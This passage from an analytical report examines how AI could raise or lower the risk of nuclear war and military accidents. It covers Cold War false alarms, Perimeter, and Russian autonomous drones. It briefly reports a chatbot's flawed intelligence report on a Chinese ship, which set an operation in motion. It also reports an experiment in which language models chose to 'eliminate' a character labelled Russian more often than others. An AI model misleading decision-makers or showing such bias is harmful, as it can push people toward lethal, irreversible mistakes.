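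The dilemma is most severe under *launch on warning*, which means firing on sensor evidence alone, before any enemy warhead has landed. This appeals to a state whose missiles sit in silos that an enemy could destroy. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Leaders have very little time to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review later partly declassified, estimated that Soviet leaders would in most circumstances have had no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and issue commands. In the 1970s, Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles from American soil. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. That year NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners estimated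 that these cut Moscow's warning to about eight minutes, but they had overestimated the missile's range, and it could not reach Moscow from the planned sites.

Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the Soviet Union nevertheless chose not to depend on launch on warning. In peacetime the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry a launch order. If an alarm reached the General Staff and its officers judged it valid, they would set up a conference call with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Those on the call could issue a "preliminary command", which only switched on the channels for a launch order. By design, the General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then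 the leaders could choose not to respond.

Soviet planners could wait like this because only a fraction of their force had to survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one document, 15% of the mobile launchers would be left and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet engineers also built backup systems, including one called Perimeter, in case the leaders were dead.

Russia's published doctrine now mentions the faster option of launching on warning. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible ground for nuclear use, and in 2024 the government added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep opponents guessing and that the underlying procedure, which outsiders cannot check, has probably stayed much the same.

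### What happened in the false alarms?

In the American false alarm of 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a training tape appeared on screens at NORAD and other command centres. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes, though fighters had already taken off.

The Soviet Union had made almost the same mistake in January 1978. The commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, but didn't tell his superiors. The computer displayed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated warheads were due to land.

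A faulty 47-cent chip caused the American false alarms of June 1980, which Podvig (2023) reconstructs from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. NORAD tested its circuits by constantly sending its subordinate centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, and the chip began to insert stray 2s into it. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

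The sensors showed no attack, and NORAD said so more than once. Pentagon officers still called a conference, then a more senior one, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Podvig cannot find a good reason for the escalation on 3 June. The officers had sound data and still gave weight to a display that contradicted it. He asks what they would have done if the display had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a row of numbers. In 1980 they could phone NORAD to check, but a call might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

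The best-known case is Stanislav Petrov's. According to Podvig, on 26 September 1983 a satellite system that had been in full service for only nine months reported one American launch and then several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch, and he reported that the alarm was false. A commission reportedly blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult light. In the popular version, which the Arms Control Association repeats from Petrov's own later account, he instead defied protocol by refusing to pass the alarm to Moscow.

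Petrov was right that the alarm was false, and his report helped. But Podvig finds no evidence that Petrov's superiors were preparing to treat it as real. He argues that, at worst, they would have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have come.

He also doubts the usual story about 25 January 1995. A scientific rocket launched from northern Norway rose to about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it and apparently raised an alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russia's leaders in a crisis, to talk to his commanders. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him only the day after the launch. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the notice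 had probably not reached the radar's operators.

Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that American and Russian missile crews have each come close to launching twice since the late 1970s. Podvig's account suggests that this is overstated for the Soviet and Russian side. His evidence is thin, since almost no documents are public and he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Still, popular accounts of these incidents depend on leaders having been ready to fire on a warning, and the procedure he describes would have prevented them from firing quickly.

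Podvig gives several reasons why the alarms came to nothing. The Soviet forces did not have to fire first, and officers expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis. They also knew their equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed. Officers would lose that useful distrust if AI worked well for years. If the same program had decided for all the centres, they might all have obeyed.

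### What an alarm is worth

Patriot crews in Iraq faced the problem that real attacks were rare, and this problem is much worse in nuclear warning. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000.

Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore:

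99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

Even with an excellent sensor, about 91% of alarms would be false. The invented rate of one false alarm every 274 years is also generous, since the American warning system produced three serious false alarms in the seven months to June 1980. At one false alarm a year, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 1 in 2,800.

Now add a second sensor that is just as good and fails for entirely unrelated reasons. Both would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days, or 0.01 times in 100 million:

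98 ÷ (98 + 0.01) ≈ 0.9999

This is why warning systems pair satellites with radars, which detect different physical effects. But suppose that some shared fault fools both sensors on one day in a million. That adds 100 false double alarms:

98 ÷ (98 + 100) ≈ 0.49

The evidence is again no better than a coin toss. Cutting each sensor's own false alarms tenfold would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the fault the sensors share. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a much fuller model of misread alarms between the United States and Russia, using random arrivals and fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

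AI could introduce shared faults into warning systems whose hardware is independent. If the satellite and radar programs both learned to recognise an attack from the same simulation, they could share its mistakes even though one processes heat and the other radio echoes. A single program that combines both data streams could also introduce a shared fault. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the faults lay in the computers between the sensors and the screens, and officers resolved the alarms by going back to the sensors. This check would be harder if AI had already interpreted the data at the sensor.

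Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack also takes time. A satellite can report a launch soon after ignition, but a radar on home territory cannot detect the missile until it comes into view. Podvig argues that because the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, its satellites could confirm an attack but could not give leaders longer to decide. Pressure on leaders to act sooner therefore also pushes them to rely on one sensor.

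### VRYAN

The calculation depends heavily on the one-in-a-million chance of attack. If a crisis raised that chance to one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would be right about 99% of the time. Leaders who wrongly believed they were in such a crisis would treat an alarm with a 9% chance of being right as almost certainly right.

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to calculate how likely an attack was. It used a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that had seemed decisive in the Second World War. About 200 people supplied it with data. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of that. The KGB thought the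 Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Alongside the model, Soviet officers stationed around the world looked for warning signs by watching blood banks, government offices and the movements of senior officials. By 1986 the KGB's catalogue listed 292 indicators, including some about the White House car park. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, publishes the East German files on the programme and quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled that officers were "required to report alarming information" even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more.

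Better computers would not have broken this feedback loop. The number of alarming reports depended partly on how many Moscow had asked for, so a rise in reports was poor evidence that danger had risen. A language model summarising such reports today could, with unwarranted confidence, present 50 responses to one instruction from anxious officials as 50 separate signs of war.

Some people saw the problem at the time. In 1984 Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote that officers must constantly assess whether a development was really a crisis. Yet the programme's routines continued into 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

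Historians disagree about how dangerous VRYAN was. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, concluded that the Soviet fear of attack was closer to genuine than to propaganda, and the advisory board agreed. The board also cited a report that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no link between the model and military plans, and could not tell how far the score influenced the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The safest conclusion is that frightened leaders received a monthly score that seemed to confirm their fear.

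### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, and only one involves a machine that can launch nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) offers a way to judge them, arguing that the risk from any use of AI depends mainly on which tasks people still do, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

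The role of people matters most where states might automate decisions, either by letting AI authorise a launch or by letting it choose targets without supervision after a leader has ordered one. Maas and colleagues found few signs that any state wanted such automation. They also describe AI that leaves the decision to people but speeds up the conflict around them, leaving them less time to decide. If a state believes that its rival has such a system, it may feel that it must act faster, even if the rival has none.

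Single points of failure could appear well outside the nuclear forces. Maas and colleagues point to power grids and the computers that supply intelligence, which affect NC3 without belonging to it. They also fear that false information, including AI-made forgeries, could mislead the people who judge whether a crisis is real. Shanahan considers these indirect routes harder to control than automated launch, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. The chatbot's report on the Chinese ship in 2026 took such a route, through ordinary intelligence channels. In a nuclear crisis, a report like that could be dangerous without reaching a launch officer if it led a president to overestimate the likelihood of an attack.

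AI could make cyberattacks on NC3 more effective, though the danger depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. The victim might not know who was responsible, or whether the intruder wanted to steal information or disable its missiles. A third country could use such an attack to try to provoke a war between two others. The balance between attack and defence also matters for *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this capability because they are hard to find. If AI helped an enemy track them, by combining data from many sensors or directing fleets of underwater drones, their owner might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis.

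Nobody has shown that AI can track a whole fleet of missile submarines, and hiding techniques may improve too. But the fear that submarines can be tracked has caused trouble before, without any AI. In the early 1980s, only 15 to 18% of Soviet missile submarines were at sea at any time, and Moscow had learned from a spy ring in the US Navy how well the Americans could follow them. The advisory board listed both among the weaknesses behind the Soviet fear of a surprise attack.

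### Could AI make it less likely?

McDonnell and colleagues think that AI could also lower the risk by making warheads safer, helping nuclear forces survive an attack, calming crises and giving leaders more time. For example, if missiles were due to land in 25 minutes and staff needed eight minutes to assess the alarm, software that cut the assessment to two minutes would give the president six more minutes to think. AI could also catch errors. They cite a 2019 proposal by Jaganath Sankaran for a system designed to produce arguments that an attack was *not* happening when everyone feared that it was.

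This is a good idea if the arguing program is independent. In the calculation above, a check that shared no faults with the sensors would help more than any improvement to the sensors. A program trained on the same data as the warning software would do little except increase confidence.

The extra minutes are less certain. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that faster analysis might encourage faster decisions. They also noted that governments could gain time by other means, and that nobody had compared these with AI. One alternative is to stop relying on launch on warning, which could give leaders hours rather than the minutes software might add. But a state can do this only if it trusts its weapons to survive an attack. AI that finds submarines could weaken that trust, and leaders could then lose more time than AI in a command centre would give them.

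### Will anyone let a machine decide?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the debate focuses on the wrong danger. Wargames such as Payne's assume that a leader would let a model decide or follow its advice against their own judgement, and the essay considers both politically absurd. Elected leaders would face public outrage, and dictators are even less willing to share power. The technology is also unsuitable, because enemies could manipulate its inputs and there is no data from nuclear wars to train it on.

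Armed forces also have little to gain from such a system. They want AI to find moving targets in conventional wars, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. The essay cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A secret programme might not appear in published requests, but this evidence and the political argument together make a deliberate handover look very unlikely in the near future.

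Two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States build an automated nuclear command system because warning times were becoming too short. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might accept their reasoning, particularly if it had also lost confidence that its submarines could retaliate.

The essay's claim about advice is weaker than its claim about launch authority. The officers of June 1980 did not hand their decisions to a machine either, but they followed a display that their own sensors contradicted, because their checklists covered what to do when missiles appeared and not what to do when the display made no sense. They took only reversible steps, which is an important limit. But a president choosing within ten minutes would depend on their assessment, and could have full control of the decision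 but only false information about the attack.

AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It warns that AI is feeding an arms race, makes misjudgements more likely, and guides manoeuvring hypersonic weapons that could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Its objection therefore rules out only one of the six pathways, automated launch.

Some of those five deserve more weight than others. False or badly sourced intelligence is the most immediate, because armed forces already use the tools involved and one such report has already started an operation. Faults shared between warning sensors could be more dangerous, but only where governments put AI into both the sensors and the system that combines them. Because American NC3 is old, there is still time to prevent that. The threat to submarines is the most speculative of the three, but it would do the most damage if it came true, since a state that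 expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has the strongest reason to fire on an alarm that has a 9% chance of being real.

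## Is Russia a likely source of such an accident?

Writers and officials in Russia, including President Vladimir Putin, have warned that military AI could do great harm, though they rarely suggest that Russia's own forces might cause it. A separate warning is that Russia's military will cause an AI Chernobyl.

### Warnings from inside Russia

According to the anniversary essay in Vzglyad, a pro-Kremlin online newspaper, the greatest risks of AI are in military use, where acting on unchecked recommendations could have irreversible political consequences. It would also be hard to establish afterwards who was at fault: the developer, the data supplier, the official who approved the system, or the person who pressed the last button.

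All of this applies to a Russian headquarters as much as to any other, but the essay's examples are Israel's targeting software and the American company Palantir. It describes Russia as a possible victim, since hackers might use AI to attack its government services portal or its national messaging app. It also cites an experiment called KillBench, in which all 15 language models tested chose to "eliminate" a character labelled as Russian more often than characters of other nationalities.

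Putin spoke on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-controlled bank Sber. Interfax's *Президент России призвал избежать лишних запретов* (2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomous AI could become a powerful tool for creation or for harm, including in the military sphere. He added that it could multiply people's mistakes and malice as well as their abilities. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ* (2026) reports that he also wanted rules listing what AI may not do without a person. But his example was the surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks that October rather than a weapon failure. He also opposed "excessive bans" in the same speech, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*.

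Two days later the weekly Argumenty i Fakty published *Страшнее ядерной бомбы* ("More terrible than the nuclear bomb", 2026). It reports military commentator Yuri Knutov's view that AI is a worse threat than nuclear weapons. Knutov has no command or policy role, so the article is evidence of what Russian newspapers will print rather than of official policy.

Putin's warning does not seem to have slowed the armed forces' work on AI. On 5 December he told young scientists in St Petersburg that the military was working "very actively" on AI for commanding troops and for new means of fighting. Sputnik's *De forma muy activa* (2026), which reports the meeting, adds that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov had called military AI one of his ministry's priority projects in June, and had said that AI was going into air defence. Russia's leaders evidently know that AI can magnify errors, but it is unclear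 whether that knowledge has changed how weapons are tested.

### The warning about Russia

No prominent figure seems to have explicitly predicted that the Russian military will cause an AI Chernobyl. The closest published argument, by CNAS in 2023, was about China. The forecast about Russia seems to combine claims that people have made separately. For example, a 2018 World Economic Forum article listed a Russian "underwater doomsday drone" among signs that nuclear powers had noticed AI's military potential. In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gregory Allen saw little reason to doubt that Putin would use autonomous weapons if they gave him an edge, but he drew no comparison with Chernobyl.

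The prediction of an "AI Chernobyl" from Russia could be right even if it has no author. It depends on four premises: that Russia takes risks with new weapons and hides the accidents, that it favors automated nuclear systems, that the war in Ukraine is pushing it to field autonomous weapons early, and that it fears an attack that would destroy its nuclear forces.

### Secrecy and risky weapons

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea, killed at least five specialists from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The defence ministry first said a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and radiation was normal. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then took the notice down. Two days after the explosion Rosatom acknowledged that its staff had been working on a radioisotope power source. The state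 weather service later reported that radiation in the city had briefly reached 4 to 16 times its usual level. Hospital workers who treated the injured said nobody had told them about the contamination.

In *Russia's Mysterious Nuclear-powered Missile Accident* (2019), an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast, Jeffrey Lewis and his co-hosts thought the explosion might have been a failed test of Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. In October 2019 an American diplomat told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had instead occurred while a Russian crew was recovering such a missile from the sea after an earlier failure. Russia has confirmed neither account.

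Burevestnik had a poor test record for years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, counted at least 13 tests from 2016 onwards, of which two partly succeeded. In October 2025 the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. If that is true, the engineers solved the main problem after a series of crashes. Those crashes would probably have ended the programme in a country where the public could object to the danger from the missile's reactor.

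These events are good evidence that Russia will accept radiation risks to get a weapon and will tell the public as little as it can afterwards, but they are poor evidence about AI. Nobody has suggested that software caused the explosion at Nyonoksa, and a missile that crashes because its reactor fails has little in common with a drone that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. Russia is also not the only country that keeps military accidents secret, as the Iran Air and Minab cases show, but its secrets last longer. Anonymous officials told American reporters about Maven's part in the Minab strike within months. A Russian official who did the same would risk a long prison sentence.

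Secrecy makes a second accident more likely by keeping the lessons of the first from people who need them. Suppose one Russian unit finds that its drones attack ambulances when snow is on the ground. If reporting the fault could embarrass a general or end a manufacturer's contract, it may go unreported, and a unit 200 kilometres away would have to discover it again. This is the strongest part of the comparison with Chernobyl, though it concerns what happens after an error, not how often errors occur.

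### Does a machine control Russia's nuclear weapons?

The Soviet armed forces put Perimeter on duty in 1985 to make sure they could retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. The system relies on command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. After launch, they would fly over the country and broadcast the order to fire to any surviving nuclear forces. Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a computer that would destroy the world by itself.

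Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who described it publicly in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it. In Yarynich's account, the system does nothing in peacetime. During a crisis the leadership can activate it, which gives advance permission to launch. A small crew in a deep bunker then checks whether it has lost contact with the high command and whether sensors for light, radiation and ground shock have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The crew is supposed to launch the command rockets only if both conditions are met.

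So Perimeter still needs leaders to decide to activate it and officers in the bunker to launch the rockets. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it. How much judgement the officers would use is uncertain, because they have instructions for what to do when the three conditions hold and would be cut off from anyone who could overrule them. After the rockets take off, the process is more automatic, since their signal could reportedly fire missiles without any action by the missiles' own crews.

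The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. There is no good public evidence of how it has changed since then, or that it contains machine learning. It has little need for machine learning, because simple equipment can check whether a communication line is dead and whether the ground has shaken, and a neural network doing the same job would be harder to predict.

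Yarynich thought, with some reason, that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A president with ten minutes to respond to an ambiguous alarm may fear that he will lose the chance to retaliate if he waits. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait. If the alarm is false, no explosions follow and the system launches nothing. This fits Podvig's account, in which the Soviet command planned to wait for nuclear explosions before firing.

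Perimeter could still fail. If it were active in a crisis, a cyberattack or a conventional strike on command posts might cut off its crew, and a single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident with one of Russia's own weapons, might then trigger its sensors. But that would require several unlikely events within a few hours, and conventional bombing alone should not be enough. The risk would be greater if Russia let software judge from intelligence reports that an attack was coming and activate the system, but there is no public evidence that it has.

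Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin announced it in the same March 2018 speech as Burevestnik, and said in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its reactor. It must navigate autonomously for most of the journey because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. That doesn't mean the drone decides whether to start a nuclear war, any more than a ballistic missile does, but neither can be counted on to turn back after launch.

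Poseidon is slow compared with a missile. At 70 knots, or about 130 kilometres an hour, it would need more than three days to cover 10,000 kilometres. The more realistic accident is therefore that Russia loses one during a test or patrol, leaving a reactor and possibly a warhead on the seabed. A navigation error could also take it into another country's waters, where a navy that detected it would have to guess whether it was armed. That would be dangerous, but there are few of these drones and a person still has to order each launch.

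Russia has been less willing than some other nuclear powers to promise that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. It did not join the statements that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, or the American and Chinese one of 2024. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly committed to human control. The lack of a promise is weak evidence that Russia plans to automate the decision, particularly since its government likes to keep opponents guessing. The existing record suggests the opposite, because rulers who went to such lengths to stop their own generals from firing in peacetime are unlikely to hand the decision to a program.

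### What do Russian drones do on their own?

The evidence for autonomy is much stronger for small drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) compares four groups of Russian drones, using official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The groups differ a great deal in how much the drones do without a person.

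The manufacturer Kronshtadt fell furthest short of its promises. Since 2021 it had advertised swarms in which one aircraft would direct up to ten smaller drones that divided tasks among themselves. Bondar found no sign that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined Kronshtadt's Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone, found many ordinary American parts and none of the onboard computing that real autonomy would need. By August 2025 Russian industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

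The Lancet, an exploding drone made by ZALA Aero, usually attacks a target that people have already chosen from another drone's video. One operator described switching on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the last part of the flight. But when the company said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

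Molniya is cruder and much more common. Volunteers first built these drones in garages from foam and plywood, for about $300 each. An operator locks the drone onto a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, simple machine vision guides it the rest of the way. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank. If a civilian van crossed the picture after the link was cut and stood out more clearly than the target, the drone might follow the van, and the operator could neither see this nor stop it.

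The V2U drone probably qualifies as an autonomous weapon. It carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer, an American Nvidia module on a Chinese board, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a public image-recognition network. The examples that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other way to communicate. This prevents the usual kind of jamming, but it also prevents operators from recalling the drone.

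Bondar concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The missing modem alone doesn't prove that the drone selects its own targets, since a cruise missile also flies without an operator but goes to a target that a person picked. Selection by the drone is likely because it also has a powerful computer and a neural network trained to find objects in pictures, and because of what Ukrainian soldiers saw the drones do.

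The most alarming incident is also open to doubt. In May 2025, according to a Ukrainian report that Bondar cites, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But the drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been able to intervene in May. Bondar also says it is an inference that the drones recognise one another by their wing markings. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which knows these weapons better than anyone outside Russia but has an interest in showing how dangerous they are.

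Claims about Russian AI weapons have been wrong before, so caution is sensible. In March 2022 the magazine WIRED reported a Russian manufacturer's claim that its KUB-BLA drone could identify targets with AI. WIRED noted that it was unclear whether the drone had done this in Ukraine, but other outlets repeated the story without that caveat. Allen traced the claim to two press releases. One described AI for industrial and farm drones without mentioning the KUB-BLA. The other said that target coordinates could come from an image taken by the drone, which is also true of weapons whose operators choose the target on a screen. The evidence for AI in the V2U is better because investigators have taken the drone apart.

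### Pressure from the war

Jamming is the main reason for Russia to give drones more autonomy. Allen predicted in 2022 that if both sides spread jammers along the front, remote control would become less useful and Russia would want weapons that could work without it. The later V2Us, which have nothing to jam, fit that prediction well.

The way Russia develops these drones adds to the risk of accidents. Belousov has praised "garage-level" development, and the state picks designs that work at the front and pays for mass production. Bondar says in CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* that military AI "cannot be built, can only be grown". This approach is quick, and it lets soldiers see a system before the contractor has finished it. But designs succeed at the front by hitting enemy equipment. Nobody there reliably counts the civilian cars that a drone hit 40 kilometres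 behind the lines, so a design with a serious fault can still be chosen.

Shared training data could spread the same fault among many drone makers. The defence ministry has built a service that gives developers combat video from drones for training neural networks, and more than 40 organisations have joined it, according to Moskva 24's report on Putin's speech, *Путин заявил, что ИИ может быть сильным инструментом* (2026). More real footage should make the networks better at the front, but it may be lopsided, because film of attacks mostly shows things that operators wanted to hit and few of the tractors and school buses that they passed over. Drones from different manufacturers could then make the same mistakes because their networks were trained on the same footage.

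Crews have little chance to make up for such faults. Bondar reports that contract soldiers may receive only three weeks of training before they reach the front. Those who then join a drone unit will have had little time to learn where the drones' software fails. Specialised schools run longer courses, of two to three months. If a drone has no link to its operator, training matters only before launch, when the crew decides whether and where to send it.

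Outside supervision is also weak. In March 2026 Russia published a draft law on AI, which would take effect in September 2027 if adopted. It sets rules on risk, liability and certification but exempts defence and security. The presidential commission on AI that Putin created in February 2026 includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service, so two of the officials who would have to investigate a military accident help to run the AI programme. Russia's military AI resembles the Soviet nuclear industry, which also had a weak regulator, more in its supervision than in its technology.

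Competition with the West matters too, though more as a long-term motive. Russian leaders have seen advanced weapons as a way to narrow a gap in conventional strength. Katarzyna Zysk, a Norwegian specialist on the Russian military, called her 2023 study of defence AI in Russia *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, which still describes the position well. Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist, studied Russia's statements on autonomous weapons at the United Nations from 2014 to 2022 and found that the wish to be treated as a great power helped shape them. A government that wants AI for prestige has reason to announce weapons early, which explains some of the exaggeration. That exaggeration becomes dangerous if commanders believe it.

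### Fear of a disarming strike

When Putin presented Burevestnik and Poseidon in 2018, he said Russia had developed such weapons because the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences. Russia fears that American missiles could destroy most of its nuclear forces and that missile defences could then stop the few that remained. Horowitz links this kind of doubt about being able to retaliate to dangerous uses of AI.

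The war has given Russian planners new reasons to worry about their nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them close to air bases, and destroyed or damaged several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Cheap drones with AI guidance could therefore threaten parts of a nuclear force that once only another nuclear power could reach. An attack that disables a radar also leaves its officers unsure what might come next.

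But Russia could lose most of its deployed warheads and still retaliate. It has roughly 1,700 warheads on deployed strategic forces. An attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave about 85, some on submarines or mobile launchers that are hard to find. Russia responded to both Ukrainian attacks with conventional weapons, which shows that damage to its nuclear forces does not automatically set off a nuclear response. However, Moscow knew roughly who had attacked and why, and two cases don't prove that it would be as restrained if the attacker were the United States.

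*Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article on AI in nuclear decisions, argues that the effects of AI depend on the strategic ideas of the people who use it, and that nuclear powers do not all understand deterrence in the same way. The designers of an American program that predicts Moscow's response to a missile deployment might assume that Moscow would see the deployment as defensive. If Russian officers saw it as preparation for a first strike, the program could be accurate about the missiles but badly wrong about the response. A Russian program could likewise misjudge Washington's response, and either mistake could lead to inadvertent escalation.

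Fear of a first strike does motivate Russia, but it has led mainly to more exotic weapons and backup command systems. There is no comparable evidence that it has led Russia to put AI in charge of nuclear warning. If it did, the most likely sign would be a contract for software to combine radar and satellite data, rather than a new command system like Perimeter.

### Does backwardness make Russia safer?

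Russia is well behind the United States and China in advanced AI. It planned to expand its computing capacity for AI from 0.073 exaflops, a measure of calculations per second, to one exaflop by 2030. Its developers often adapt foreign models, such as Meta's Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, instead of building their own from scratch. *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), published by T-invariant, a news site that covers Russian science, argues that Russia puts military uses first even as it falls behind in supercomputers and language models.

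Russia's limits in AI make some disasters less likely. A state with no leading model is less likely to be the first to lose control of one, and an army with few computers will find it harder to put AI into every headquarters. These limits do little to reduce the danger from drones, because a V2U needs only a small neural network and a computer board that fits in its body. Allen made the same point with the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to hunt for radars since the late 1980s without any modern AI. Weak software that nobody can override may be more dangerous than good software under supervision.

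Russia's reliance on foreign technology also makes faults harder to fix. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that investigators had identified in Russian drones came from American companies. Putin insists that defence must use domestic AI, but many of the parts it runs on are foreign, and because of sanctions their makers will not knowingly help Russian engineers fix them. If Nvidia found a fault that made a module give wrong results in extreme cold, an ordinary customer could get advice and a correction, but a Russian drone builder who had bought the module through a middleman might learn of the fault from a public notice, or not at all.

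Central control is a better safeguard, but only for the weapons it covers. It is strong over nuclear forces and national AI policy but weak over the drone workshops, which the ministry values because they don't wait for permission. Russia's tradition of obedience is therefore a strong reason to think an automated nuclear launch is unlikely, but hardly a reason to think the same of an accident with a faulty drone.

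### Which accidents are plausible?

It is very plausible that a Russian drone would kill civilians because its software picked the wrong target, and this may already have happened more than once. Such deaths could add up to a large total without any single event resembling Chernobyl. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. If one in 100 followed the wrong object and killed one person, the toll would be 22 a month, or 264 a year. That is close to the number who died on Iran Air 655, but the deaths would be spread over a year of attacks, and few people could tell which ones were caused by error. Russian forces have also struck homes, hospitals and aid workers on purpose, as Allen stresses, so investigators would have to show that a death was unintended before calling it an accident.

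Air defence is the most likely source of a single disaster that the whole world would notice. On 25 December 2024 Russian missiles damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's aviation agency first suggested that the plane had hit birds. Ten months later Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system and a Ukrainian drone nearby. There is no evidence that AI was involved. But the conditions are like those of the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, with crews expecting an attack and civilian aircraft in the same sky, and Belousov has said that Russia is now adding AI to these defences. Better software could prevent another such accident, but if it were badly tested or crews trusted it too much, it could cause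 one that killed several hundred people.

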